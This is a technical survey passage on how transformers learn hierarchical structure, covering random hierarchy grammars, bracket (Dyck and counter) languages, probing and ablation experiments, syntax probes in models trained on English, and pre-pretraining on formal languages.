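Parley's account of learning builds on a family of grammars called the random hierarchy model. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) describes the model in detail. Each of the v symbols at a level has m equally likely rules, each of which replaces the symbol with s symbols from the next level. The rules are random, except that no two symbols can produce the same sequence. After L levels, every string has sᴸ tokens and every tree has the same shape. Anyone who knows the rules can therefore identify a string's phrases without ambiguity.

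*Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) studies how much data a model needs to learn such a grammar by predicting the last token. With v = 32, m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3, the grammar generates about 67 million different strings of eight tokens. A fourth level would raise the number of strings to about 10¹⁵, so counting whole strings quickly becomes infeasible.

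Correlations offer a shortcut. If the same nonterminal can produce two different pairs of tokens, both pairs have the same correlation with the last token. A learner can therefore group pairs by their correlations, treat each group as a nonterminal, and repeat the procedure one level up. Correlations weaken with distance in the tree, so it takes more data to detect them at higher levels. Cagnetta and Wyart calculate the number of training strings needed for level ℓ:

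P(ℓ) = v m²ˡ⁻¹ / (1 − m/vˢ⁻¹), where l in the exponent is the level ℓ

In the example, this gives about 340, 22,000 and 1.4 million strings for the three levels. As the learner masters each level, the average number of possible last tokens falls from 32 to 8.7, then 3.1, then 1.7. The test loss of three-layer transformers fell in steps that roughly matched these predictions.

Cagnetta and Wyart also examined convolutional networks, in which each layer combines neighbouring positions. They replaced the tokens under a nonterminal with others that the same nonterminal could have produced. Once the training set reached the predicted size, the higher layers barely responded to the change, so these layers had come to represent the nonterminal rather than the particular tokens.

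Cagnetta and Wyart did not prove that gradient descent, the usual training method, finds this grouping strategy. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, later proved that deep convolutional networks can learn fixed-tree grammars level by level, though their proof covers training on strings labelled with their root symbol. Cagnetta and colleagues found that convolutional networks improve faster than transformers on these grammars as training data increases.

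In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) trained masked transformers on 16-token strings from binary trees and compared their predictions with exact ones during training. They computed the exact predictions with belief propagation, a simpler algorithm that inside-outside reduces to when the tree's shape is known. They also wrote versions of belief propagation that ignored correlations from the upper levels of the tree. As training went on, the model's probabilities matched versions that included more and more levels.

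The trained model also made the errors that belief propagation would make. On strings without the upper-level correlations, it was exactly as accurate as a version of the algorithm designed for strings that have them. This is better evidence that the two use the same method than a high score on ordinary strings, which many methods could achieve.

Two studies extend these results to models that predict every next token. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, found that the loss over all positions has the same stages as the loss on the last token. In *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2026), probes showed that early layers collect local patterns and later layers combine them into a summary for the next prediction. According to Parley, those experiments also used a fixed tree.

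### Grammars with varying tree shapes

A fixed tree makes parsing much easier, since the phrase boundaries are always in the same places. In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) therefore gave each nonterminal both two-symbol and three-symbol rules. The ambiguity is controlled by f, the fraction of all possible pairs, and of all possible triples, that the rules can produce. If a b c is one of the grammar's triples, there is a probability f that b c is also one of its pairs.

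Networks trained to name the root symbol of a string needed an amount of data that grew as a power law in the number of rules and the vocabulary size, as theory had predicted. These networks received the correct root symbol as a label during training, while Parley's later models received only the strings.

Parley's grammar has depth 3, eight symbols per level and f = 1/4, which gives each nonterminal two binary rules and 16 ternary ones. The generator picks a binary or a ternary rule with equal probability. The top two levels can form 12 shapes with four to nine branches, each of which then splits into two or three tokens:

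16 × 1 + 32 × 2 + 64 × 2 + 128 × 3 + 256 × 3 + 512 × 1 = 1,872 shapes

The shape with only ternary rules has 13 nonterminals, including the root, and yields 8 × 16¹³ strings (about 10¹⁶), which is too many for a model to memorise.

Parley trained one set of models on all the tree shapes and another on the all-ternary shape alone. Both sets had to predict the last token, and Parley tested them on new all-ternary strings. The test is severe for the models trained on all the shapes, because only about one in 8,000 of their training strings is all-ternary. Parley calls the shape practically unseen, but at 128 strings per step, a model would have been trained on about 33,000 examples of it by the last checkpoint.

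One weakness of the test is that a model could in principle recognise the all-ternary shape from its lack of padding. Strings have between 8 and 27 tokens, and Parley padded shorter strings with zeros. Only the all-ternary shape reaches 27 tokens.

### Calculating the loss plateaus

Early in training, the models predict the last token from the two before it. On a fixed ternary tree, a token c can follow the pair a b only if a b c is one of the grammar's triples. Each of the eight tokens completes a triple with probability 1/4, which leaves vf = 2 candidates on average and a loss of about ln 2 = 0.69. Guessing evenly among all eight would give a loss of ln 8 = 2.08.

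When the shapes vary, a may instead be the end of one phrase and b c a phrase of its own. Then c only has to form a pair with b, and about two tokens qualify in this way as well. The model cannot tell from a and b alone which case it faces, so it must spread its probability over about four candidates, for a loss of ln 4 = 1.39. Some tokens qualify in both ways, however, which lowers the loss by f ln 2 = 0.17:

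ln(vf) + (1 − f) ln 2 = 0.69 + 0.52 = 1.21

Parley calls this problem bigram-trigram confusion. The model does not know whether to apply the statistics for two-token sequences (bigrams) or three-token sequences (trigrams). The varying-tree models first plateaued close to the calculated loss. This plateau also shows that they were not yet using the padding to identify the shape.

The formulas assume a large vf, but here vf is only 2. Parley found the varying-tree formula accurate on sampled grammars even at this setting. Without the approximation, though, the expressions behind the two formulas come to about 0.91 and 1.31, so the true gap is probably closer to 0.4 than to 0.52.

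To resolve the confusion, a model has to find where the last phrase begins. If tokens 22–24 form a phrase, the last three tokens almost certainly do too, so a model that detects this can reach the lower fixed-tree loss.

For the later plateaus, Parley ran a version of inside-outside that is given the rules for the lower levels and treats all possible rules above them as equally likely. Its losses were almost the same for fixed and varying trees when f was below about 3/8. In that range, a string may be ambiguous locally, but the rules as a whole usually allow only one tree shape.

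### Which phrases become decodable

Parley trained linear probes to predict three phrase types in all-ternary strings, each from the hidden state at the phrase's last token. The probes' accuracy rose in step with the falls in loss:

| Stage | Training step examined | What the loss corresponds to | Newly decodable phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 1,024 | Last three tokens, boundary unknown | None |
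| 1b | 16,384 | Last three tokens, boundary known | Tokens 22–24 |
| 2 | 262,144 | Inside-outside with two levels of rules | Tokens 19–21 |
| 3 | 2,097,152 | Inside-outside with all the rules | Tokens 1–9 |

The order makes sense because, at stage 2, the model needs both of the phrases beside the last phrase to predict its type. Knowing only the phrase at tokens 22–24 helps locate the boundary but excludes few types for the last phrase. Allen-Zhu and Li also saw low levels become decodable before high ones on cfg3, but had no calculated losses to compare with the probe results.

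The same type of probe failed on the early checkpoints, so its later success must reflect something the model learned. But the probes were applied only to all-ternary strings, in which the phrases are always in the same places, so their accuracy does not show that the model had learned to locate the phrases. The fall from the first plateau is better evidence that it had.

Parley's evidence consists of probe results and loss values, with no interventions on the model. Probes can decode the phrases at the right times, but the experiments do not show that the model uses them. A loss at the theoretical minimum means the model's probabilities match those of the inside-outside algorithm, but it does not show how the model calculates them.

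### How the layers divide the work

In fully trained models with six and twelve layers, the probe's accuracy on the largest phrase, tokens 1–9, levelled off at about the middle layer. Parley then trained probes to predict the missing token from the hidden state at the last visible position. Their loss kept falling through the second half of the network to the best possible value. In models early in training, the loss stopped falling after the first few layers.

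Parley interprets the first half as an inside pass and the second as an outside pass. The inside pass produces false phrases, such as the final B in the toy example, which the model can reject only by using information from the rest of the string. Probes on shorter strings with other tree shapes showed roughly the same pattern, so the division does not depend on recognising the longest strings by their lack of padding.

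The evidence is weaker for an outside pass than for an inside pass. Many algorithms could improve a prediction gradually, and Parley did not probe for the intermediate outside probabilities, such as the probability of each type for the last phrase. The change came halfway through both networks, although the grammar needs the same number of steps in each. The twelve-layer model must have spread those steps over more layers, so its layers do not correspond one-to-one to steps of the algorithm.

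Models trained only on the all-ternary shape had no separate second half. With three layers for three levels of grammar, the best loss for stage 1 was already available after the first layer, for stage 2 after the second, and for stage 3 after the third.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues had shown how a transformer could work out a missing token on a fixed tree without a downward pass. Their hand-built example finds the token while still moving up the tree, but it needs more memory to do so. With q symbols, each hidden state must hold about q² numbers, enough for a table that pairs every possible type of the enclosing phrase with every possible missing token.

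### How many layers parsing needs

The construction by Zhao and colleagues handles any context-free grammar with two-symbol rules, but it needs 2n − 1 layers for sentences of up to n words, because each layer processes spans of a single length. It also needs an attention head for every nonterminal. A grammar extracted from the Penn Treebank has 1,600 nonterminals and an average sentence has about 25 words, so the model would need about 50 layers with 1,600 heads each, compared with BERT's 12 layers with 12 heads each.

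Zhao and colleagues reduced the model's width with an approximation that kept only the most common nonterminals and compressed the probabilities. This cut the number of heads to 15 without changing the number of layers, but the parsing score (F1, which is 100 for perfect trees) fell from 78.8 to 71.3.

Other constructions need fewer layers because they process a whole level of the tree at once. The construction for binary grammars in *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies* has a depth that grows with the logarithm of the string's length. The construction by Nandakumar and colleagues does not cover Parley's grammar, in which, as in cfg3f, a single nonterminal can have rules of different lengths.

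Parley could not get three-layer models to reach the best possible loss on varying trees. It tried wider models with about as many parameters as the six-layer ones, about 10 million training steps and a range of learning rates. Six-layer models trained better and more stably, and twelve-layer models did no better than six-layer ones. Parley conjectures that the minimum is four layers, one more than the depth of the grammar. But the failed attempts don't prove that no three-layer solution exists, and all these experiments used a single grammar depth.

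## Bracket languages: variables that can be read out but are not used

The grammar experiments found phrases in the hidden states of transformers but did not test whether the models use them. Researchers have tested this in a simpler setting, languages of balanced brackets. In one set of experiments, removing two decodable variables barely affected accuracy, while blocking a single attention weight reduced it to chance.

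### Dyck languages

A Dyck language contains every string of balanced brackets. Each opening bracket has a closing bracket of the same type, and pairs can nest but not cross, so [()] is in the language and ([)] is not. A context-free grammar with one nonterminal, X, generates these strings by replacing each X with either nothing or the sequence "opening bracket, X, matching closing bracket, X".

Bracket strings isolate nesting, the feature that makes context-free languages hard. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) point out in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* that every context-free language can be made from a Dyck language by filtering out some strings and replacing the symbols.

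The standard way to check a string uses a stack, a list that grows and shrinks at one end only. A parser adds each opening bracket to the stack and removes it when its partner arrives. Three latent variables describe the parser's progress:

- Depth is the number of brackets still open.
- The top of the stack is the most recent bracket still open. It determines which closing bracket can come next.
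- Distance is the number of steps between two tokens, such as a bracket and its match, in the tree that the nesting forms.

For the string ( [ { } ] ), the first two variables take these values after each token:

| Token | ( | [ | { | } | ] | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Top of the stack | ( | [ | { | [ | ( | empty |

The outer brackets are five positions apart in the text but only two steps apart in the tree.

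Most experiments limit how deeply the brackets nest. Dyck-(k, m) has k types of bracket and a maximum depth of m. Yao and colleagues argue that a limit makes the language more like human language, in which clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses rarely go more than three deep. They also prove that a two-layer transformer can generate such a language. In their construction, the first layer attends to all earlier tokens to calculate the depth at each position. The second layer uses the depths to find the last bracket still open, which is the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. After ( [ { }, for example, the depth is 2, and the most recent opening bracket at depth 2 is [.

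### Removing variables and masking attention

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on Dyck-(20, 10). The largest had about 135,000 parameters. Opening brackets are random, so Sharma and colleagues scored the models on closing brackets that came at least ten positions after their partners. The models got 98.2% to 100% of these right. Four more models, trained on languages with up to 40 bracket types and depths of up to 18, all scored above 99.8%.

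Linear probes on the final layer's hidden states predicted depth moderately well in the largest base model, with a correlation of 0.67. Distance was barely decodable, with a correlation of only 0.35 and an R² of −0.17, meaning that the probe's errors were larger than if it had always guessed the average.

The top of the stack was much easier to find. A probe identified its type perfectly, and the attention weights also revealed it. At closing brackets, the second layer put at least 98% of its attention on the top of the stack, compared with less than 2% under uniform attention.

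To test whether the model uses depth and distance, Sharma and colleagues removed the directions that the probes had found:

h′ = h − Ph

Here h is a hidden state and P projects it onto the probe's directions. Removing depth had no effect on accuracy in the harder languages. For distance, they removed increasing numbers of the 64 dimensions and compared the fall in accuracy with the effect of removing random directions:

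| Dimensions removed | Probe's directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

They then masked the attention from each closing bracket to the true top of the stack. In the harder languages, accuracy fell by 0.967 on average, compared with 0.014 when they masked a random connection. What remained was close to the accuracy of guessing among the bracket types:

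| Language | Accuracy before | Accuracy after masking | Guessing among k types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(20, 18) | 99.99% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Dyck-(30, 14) | 99.8% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Dyck-(40, 10) | 99.9% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Dyck-(40, 18) | 99.9% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

The masked models apparently still predicted that a bracket would close, but not which type.

The accuracy measure makes this contrast more likely, because the top of the stack is enough to determine the correct closing bracket, without the depth. Depth matters for other predictions, since a string can end only at depth 0 and the next symbol must be a closing bracket when the depth is at its maximum. The test on distant closing brackets measures neither of these, so the models may use depth for them even though removing it did not reduce accuracy on this test.

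### Where the model retrieves the bracket type

Sharma and colleagues used activation patching to find the step at which the bracket type reaches the closing position. They changed the type of one opening bracket and kept the cases in which the model then predicted the wrong closing bracket. They then reran the altered string, replacing one hidden state at the closing position with its value from the original run. They did this after the embedding and after each of the two steps in both layers.

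Replacing the hidden state recovered none of the original prediction when done before the second layer's attention (called layer-1 attention in the paper, which numbers layers from 0), and all of it when done afterward.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect recovery was inevitable, because no later step moves information between positions. The zero recovery before it is more informative, because it indicates that the closing position does not yet hold the bracket type in a form the model can use, and that the second layer's attention moves it there.

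The model must somehow direct that attention to the right bracket, which complicates the claim that it does not use depth and distance. It computes attention weights from a query vector for the token that attends and a key vector for each token it could attend to, both derived from hidden states. In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues report that removing the probe's directions from the queries and keys reduced attention to the top of the stack, by 0.78 when they removed 8 dimensions and by 0.89 when they removed 32.

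They conclude that these directions probably help determine where the model attends. If so, the finding that they are not used applies only to the direct path from the final hidden states to the output. Similarly, in Yao and colleagues' construction, depth guides attention, and the output depends on what attention retrieves.

The evidence for this second role is only suggestive. Sharma and colleagues did not compare against random directions for the queries and keys, although random directions did great damage in their main experiment. Their probes also read the final layer, while the second layer's attention uses the first layer's hidden states, where the same directions may represent something else.

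### Counter languages

Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, reports that removing depth destroys a model's accuracy. A machine can check counter languages by counting. They include Dyck-1, which has one type of bracket, and Shuffle-k, which interleaves k independent Dyck-1 strings. The string ([)] is in Shuffle-2 because the round brackets balance and so do the square ones. A parser for Shuffle-k must track k depths but does not need to know which bracket opened last.

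Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025), in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, trained transformers with one layer and four heads on these languages and used probes to decode the depths from the hidden states. Control probes trained on randomised labels did far worse. They explicitly made no claim about whether the models used the depths.

Singh trained similar models, fitted a linear probe for each depth and removed the main direction in the probe's weights. The share of strings that the model predicted without error fell to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect. This measure is strict because one error makes the whole string count as wrong. A model that was right at 90% of positions, with independent errors, would get only about 0.5% of 50-token strings entirely right. Accuracy at individual positions also fell, but less steeply.

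Singh passed the edited hidden states only through the output head, the last step that turns them into predictions, and did not rerun the rest of the model. Sharma and colleagues' depth and distance probes also read the final layer, so removing their directions there tests the same short path. The two studies differ more in what the output requires:

| | Sharma and colleagues | Singh |
|---|---|---|
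| Model's task | Predict the next token | List all the brackets that could come next |
| What the scored output depends on | Type of the bracket at the top of the stack | Whether each depth is above zero |
| Effect of removing depth | None in the harder languages | Nearly all strings contain an error |

In Shuffle-k, an opening bracket is always allowed, and a closing bracket is allowed exactly when the depth for its type is above zero. To predict the allowed brackets with a linear output head, the model needs its final hidden state to have, for each bracket type, a direction that separates depth zero from all other depths. A linear probe for depth is likely to pick up that direction, and removing it will make the output wrong. By the criteria of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, this part of the representation is not emergent, because the task requires it.

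Singh's experiment is good evidence that the output head uses whether a depth is above zero. It does not test how the model counts, or whether any part of it uses the difference between depths of 2 and 3.

### Checking that a variable is gone

Both studies assume that removing a probe's direction removes the variable, but *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a simple counterexample. Suppose a hidden state holds two copies of a variable, h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y. The model's accuracy collapses if it relies on the first copy and stays the same if it relies on the second. Neither result shows whether the model needs y, because the hidden state still contains y.

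Jiang found the same problem in real networks, including four-layer models trained to label each position in a Dyck string with its depth. These models lost close to a third of their accuracy when Jiang removed the probe's direction, yet a new probe recovered depth as well as before. To remove depth more thoroughly, Jiang repeatedly trained a probe and removed its direction, training each new probe on what was left. In the transformer, removing 32 of the 128 dimensions this way eliminated 83% of the accuracy above chance, compared with 4% for random directions. This is much better evidence that the model uses depth, though one would expect that of a model trained to output it.

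Neither Sharma and colleagues nor Singh reports refitting a probe after the removal, so neither the small effects in the first study nor the collapse in the second establishes whether the model needs depth. The masking result avoids this problem because it does not depend on a probe.

Jiang's work also suggests why removing random directions did more damage than removing the distance probe's directions. Training a probe can yield a direction along which the hidden states hardly vary, and removing that direction changes little, whether or not the model uses the variable. In one of Jiang's pretrained models, the hidden states varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one.

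A probe's results also depend on what the model learned to predict. Jiang trained some models to name the bracket type at the top of the stack and others to give the depth, using the same strings. At positions where simple counts gave no clue to the type, a probe on the transformer's third layer identified it 96% of the time in models trained to name it, but only 54% of the time in models trained to give the depth, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

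### Many solutions to the same task

Even a reliable intervention describes only the models it was run on, and transformers can solve Dyck languages in very different ways. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, analysed two-layer transformers in which the first layer's output depends only on each bracket's type and depth. They proved that, apart from degenerate cases, a model can predict strings of every length optimally only if its second layer satisfies a balance condition:

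(e₁ − e₂)ᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q (e₃ − e₄) = 0

The vectors e₁ and e₂ are the first layer's outputs for an opening bracket and its partner, and e₃ and e₄ are its outputs for any two closing brackets. The matrices W_K and W_Q produce the keys and queries. In words, the difference between the attention scores of the two brackets in a pair must be the same whichever closing bracket attends to them. The rest of the layer can then make the pair's contributions cancel. They must cancel because a completed pair does not affect what comes next, and a long enough run of completed pairs would otherwise outweigh the bracket that is still open.

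Many attention patterns satisfy the condition, including uniform attention, which gives every earlier token the same weight. In `( [ { }`, the contributions of `{` and `}` cancel, leaving `(` at depth 1 and `[` at depth 2. The layer's second step can then pick the deeper bracket and predict `]`. Wen and colleagues trained models with uniform attention to more than 99% accuracy, so selective attention was not necessary, as with the fixed-attention model on cfg3f.

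A model of this type needs depth to work out which bracket opened last. Masking attention to the top of the stack would cause errors both in this model and in one with stack-like attention, so that test alone cannot distinguish them. But masking random brackets would also cause errors in this type of model, because their partners would no longer cancel. Random masking had only a tiny effect on Sharma and colleagues' models, which is good evidence that those models do not work this way.

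Ordinary training does not reliably produce stack-like attention. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer, one-head models on Dyck-(2, 4) from 40 random starting points. All were at least 97% accurate, but their attention patterns varied widely. On one test string, the average squared difference between two models' patterns was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for random patterns.

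Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, had earlier found a head that attended to the last unclosed bracket, the one that would be at the top of a stack, when every string began with a special starting symbol. Without the symbol, attention on Dyck-2 almost never matched a stack, yet accuracy was nearly perfect on strings of the lengths used in training. One of Sharma and colleagues' models retrieved the bracket in its first layer, while the rest did so in their second.

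Inspecting individual weight matrices can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues proved that setting some weights to zero in a large enough random transformer can almost always make it approximate any given smaller transformer. Two networks made this way can share any one chosen matrix and still compute different functions, so inspecting that matrix could not distinguish them. Wen and colleagues also found that models trained to copy Dyck strings sometimes attended mainly to closing brackets, which does not help with copying. An attention pattern that looks meaningful, such as the attention between phrase ends in the cfg3 models, therefore needs supporting evidence from an intervention.

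Models trained on natural text may not have a single mechanism for closing brackets. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters as they closed one to four parentheses in a line of code. Many attention heads and neurons promoted an answer, but most of the accurate ones were accurate for only one of the four numbers of parentheses. In CodeLlama-7b, a single head was right almost every time, while the whole model was right 96% of the time. Amplifying the more reliable parts raised some models' accuracy from 0% to around 100%, so those models had contained the right answer, but less reliable parts had outweighed it.

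### A test with subjects and verbs

Sharma and colleagues repeated their experiments on artificial sentences that tested subject-verb agreement. Each sentence had one subject, up to three prepositional phrases and a final marker at which the model had to choose a singular or plural verb. The nouns in the phrases were randomly singular or plural, so they did not indicate which verb was correct.

Four models with the same two-layer, one-head design were 99.2% to 99.4% accurate, no matter how many phrases intervened. In three of them, masking the second layer's attention from the verb marker to the subject reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth retrieved part of the information in its first layer, and its accuracy collapsed only when the researchers masked both layers.

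Probes could decode whether the subject was singular or plural and, on sentences like those in their training data, the number of intervening phrases. Sharma and colleagues say the models do not need the phrase count, but report no experiment that removes it. The claim is plausible mainly because the phrase count does not affect which verb is correct.

The sentences came from a template designed so that the only cue to the right verb was the number of one particular noun, which the model had to retrieve. Sharma and colleagues note that such tasks may favour a single sharp attention connection, and that tasks which combine several variables could give a different result. Ordinary English often has extra cues to agreement, such as "this" or "these" before the subject, so a model trained on it could choose the right verb in several ways.

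## Whether the grammar findings hold for English

In the experiments so far, researchers wrote the grammar that generated the text. For English, one question is whether models trained on natural text contain similar structure. Another is whether training on a formal language helps a model learn natural text. The answers could differ, since training on brackets could, for example, improve a model's memory for earlier tokens without teaching it anything about English phrases.

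### Syntactic probes on natural text

An artificial grammar supplies a correct parse for each string, but linguists disagree about how to parse English. Many probing studies use dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. Others, such as *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026), use a different theory of syntax. If a probe fails to find a tree, the model may lack syntax, or it may represent sentences with a different structure from the one the annotators used.

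The probabilities of English are also unknown. Parley could calculate the lowest loss achievable with each level of a grammar and compare those losses with what the probes found. Nobody can do that calculation for English, so researchers can't tie a fall in loss to a particular level of phrase structure.

Much of the probing work builds on *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, which Hewitt and Manning published in 2019. Their probe is a matrix B that makes distances between hidden states match distances in the dependency tree:

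‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

In "cats chase dogs", both nouns depend on the verb, so "cats" and "dogs" should be two links apart. The distances are the same in "dogs chase cats", so they don't show which noun is the subject.

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a probe that also uses the direction from one word's vector to another's (*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*). It recovered the type and direction of syntactic relations and did nearly twice as well as the structural probe. The information was in a small subspace of the middle layers and was more precise in newer models.

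Other studies also point to the middle layers. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, reports that researchers most often find syntax there, though usually with weaker signals in other layers too. *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* (2025) found that six models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, process syntax in similar layers. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) partly confirmed the common view that models process syntax before meaning.

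This loosely resembles the cfg3 models, in which larger phrases became decodable in later layers. But the best layer depends on what researchers measure. In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, each of 13 models had its strongest results for two syntactic contrasts at different layers.

There are also signs that the syntax a probe can decode may have little to do with what a model outputs. According to the review, probes recover different types of syntax about equally well, although models handle some types better than others. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found that results from syntax probes do not explain how models perform on targeted tests of grammar. The paper also cites Tucker and colleagues (2021), who erased information that a probe had identified. This could change a model's behaviour in the predicted way, but not reliably across models or probes.

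### Redirecting attention to the wrong noun

Four attention heads in the smallest GPT-2 tend to attend from a verb to its subject. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested whether the model relies on them. They used 48 sentences with a subject and a distractor noun, such as "The woman by the window is". Each had one continuation that suited the subject ("amused") and one that suited the distractor ("dusty"). At the verb, they forced all four heads to attend only to the distractor.

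They measured how strongly the model treated the true subject as the subject:

σ = (P − P_d) / (P_s − P_d)

Here P is the probability of "amused" when the only choices are "amused" and "dusty". P_s is the same probability after "The woman is", and P_d is the probability after "The window is". A score of 1 means the model behaves as if "woman" were the only noun, and 0 means it behaves as if "window" were.

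The average score fell from 0.94 to 0.72. If these heads determined which noun the model treats as the subject, the score should have fallen below 0.5. Timkey and Linzen also redirected random sets of four other heads, which had a larger effect than the subject-verb heads in 12% of simulations. This is too often to conclude that the subject-verb heads are special. Results on a second measure, based on the probabilities of all possible next words, narrowly favoured the subject-verb heads; random heads had a larger effect in only 3.5% of simulations.

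By contrast, masking one attention connection reduced most of Sharma and colleagues' models to chance on their templated agreement test. Those models had two heads in total, while the smallest GPT-2 has 144, so in GPT-2 information about the subject can reach the verb by many other routes. Timkey and Linzen suggest this redundancy as one explanation. Another is that the heads mattered earlier in training but no longer do. The contrast may therefore be due as much to model size as to the difference between templates and English.

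### Editing a word's grammatical role

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, got much clearer results by editing hidden states. They propose that a model represents a sentence as a set of pairs, each made up of a filler (such as a word) and a role (its position in the structure):

h ≈ W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The vectors fᵢ and rᵢ represent a filler and its role. The tensor product, ⊗, multiplies every number in one by every number in the other, so "polite" describing the subject has a different encoding from "polite" describing the object. A simple sum of word vectors would be the same for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". W and b convert the sum of the tensor products into a hidden state.

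Their most detailed tests used GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. Three of the six tasks involved English syntax: making sentences passive, changing them from past to present tense, and turning statements into questions. The model had learned from natural text, but the test sentences came from a context-free grammar, so the researchers knew the correct parse of each one.

McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to the model's hidden states at each layer. They assumed that a token's hidden state encodes that token and all earlier ones, each with a role such as "subject noun" or "adjective describing the object". They then replaced the hidden states for the input with the formula's output and let the model write its answer. The model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on all six tasks. Roles based only on word order worked less well.

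To find out whether the model uses the individual pairs, they moved words from one role to another. For example, they took the hidden states for "The economists stopped the polite tourists" and made "polite" describe the economists instead:

h′ = h − W(f ⊗ r₁) + W(f ⊗ r₂)

Here f is the vector for "polite", r₁ is its old role and r₂ is its new role. McCoy and colleagues made this change at every layer and token where the formula predicted a difference. The edit succeeded if the model answered as though the sentence had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists".

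In the tense task, such edits worked 98.0% of the time for adjectives, 89.2% for prepositional phrases and 95.8% for relative clauses. Moving a relative clause could also require the model to change a verb from singular to plural. The average success rate over 31 kinds of edit, including those in arithmetic, logic and code, was 90.3%.

Edits that followed sentence structure usually worked, while edits that followed only word order usually failed, so word order alone does not explain these results. McCoy and colleagues also tried changing only the hidden states of the edited word. This worked almost as well for replacing one word with another, but much less well for changing a word's role. The model apparently spreads information about structure over many tokens.

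These experiments are good evidence that a model trained on natural text can use syntactic roles. But the prompts were explicit instructions to change a sentence's syntax, and a model can hardly make a sentence passive without identifying its subject and object. The roles are therefore not clearly emergent by the criteria of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, because a simple function could read them from the correct answer. The experiments also don't show that GPT-OSS uses these roles when it is just predicting the next word.

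Another of McCoy and colleagues' experiments found less evidence of syntactic structure. They examined the hidden state at the full stop after a sentence in seven models, including GPT-OSS. A separately trained decoder could often reconstruct the whole sentence from that state. When the sentences varied in structure, roles based on word position approximated the hidden states much better than roles based on dependency trees.

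Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, applied the same idea to OLMo-2-13B, another model with downloadable weights. In one example, the model reads "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", and the correct next word is "actor". They used the formula to change "actor" to "linguist" in the model's activations, and compared this with ordinary activation patching, which copies activations from a run on the sentence about the linguist. The two methods had almost identical effects across layers and positions (r = 0.9998). But the subject was always the second word, so the experiment cannot distinguish a grammatical role from a fixed position.

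### Training on brackets before English

Pre-pretraining is a short phase of training on artificial sequences before training on natural text. If this phase helps the model learn English, the artificial language may have taught it something that English requires. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (*Injecting structural hints*, 2023) had already trained models on nested brackets and other formal languages to study what prepares a model for natural language.

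In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) argued that a good language for this purpose should be hierarchical and learnable by transformers in a way that extends to longer strings. They expected k-Shuffle Dyck, the Shuffle-k language from the previous section, to be particularly suitable. Its crossing brackets resemble certain dependencies in Swiss German. Counting is enough to check whether a string belongs to it, whereas ordinary Dyck languages with several bracket types also require comparisons between positions.

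Hu and colleagues pre-pretrained models with 160 million parameters and then trained them on about 665 million tokens of C4, a collection of web text. k-Shuffle Dyck gave the lowest final loss. Only 500 steps of pre-pretraining worked best, and longer training on brackets did harm. Ordinary Dyck strings helped less, copied strings such as 123123 did not help, and random strings made the loss worse. Artificial text that matched k-Shuffle Dyck's statistics for sequences of up to three tokens, but did not follow its bracket rule, was also less effective.

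In a larger test, pre-pretraining reduced the number of tokens a model with 1 billion parameters needed to reach the same loss from 1.63 billion to 1.10 billion, a saving of 33%. It also improved scores on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. For example, "Only Bill would ever complain" is grammatical and "Even Bill would ever complain" is not. An extra phase of training on web text did not improve these scores.

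Hu and colleagues credit these gains to structural knowledge that carries over from brackets to English. To test this, they identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for k-Shuffle Dyck, then ablated the other half after the model had also learned English. The model did much better with the heads they kept than with a random half or with the other half alone. The heads were therefore still important, but they may not have been doing the same job. A head that finds an earlier bracket might also be good at finding an earlier word, which is useful for much more than grammar.

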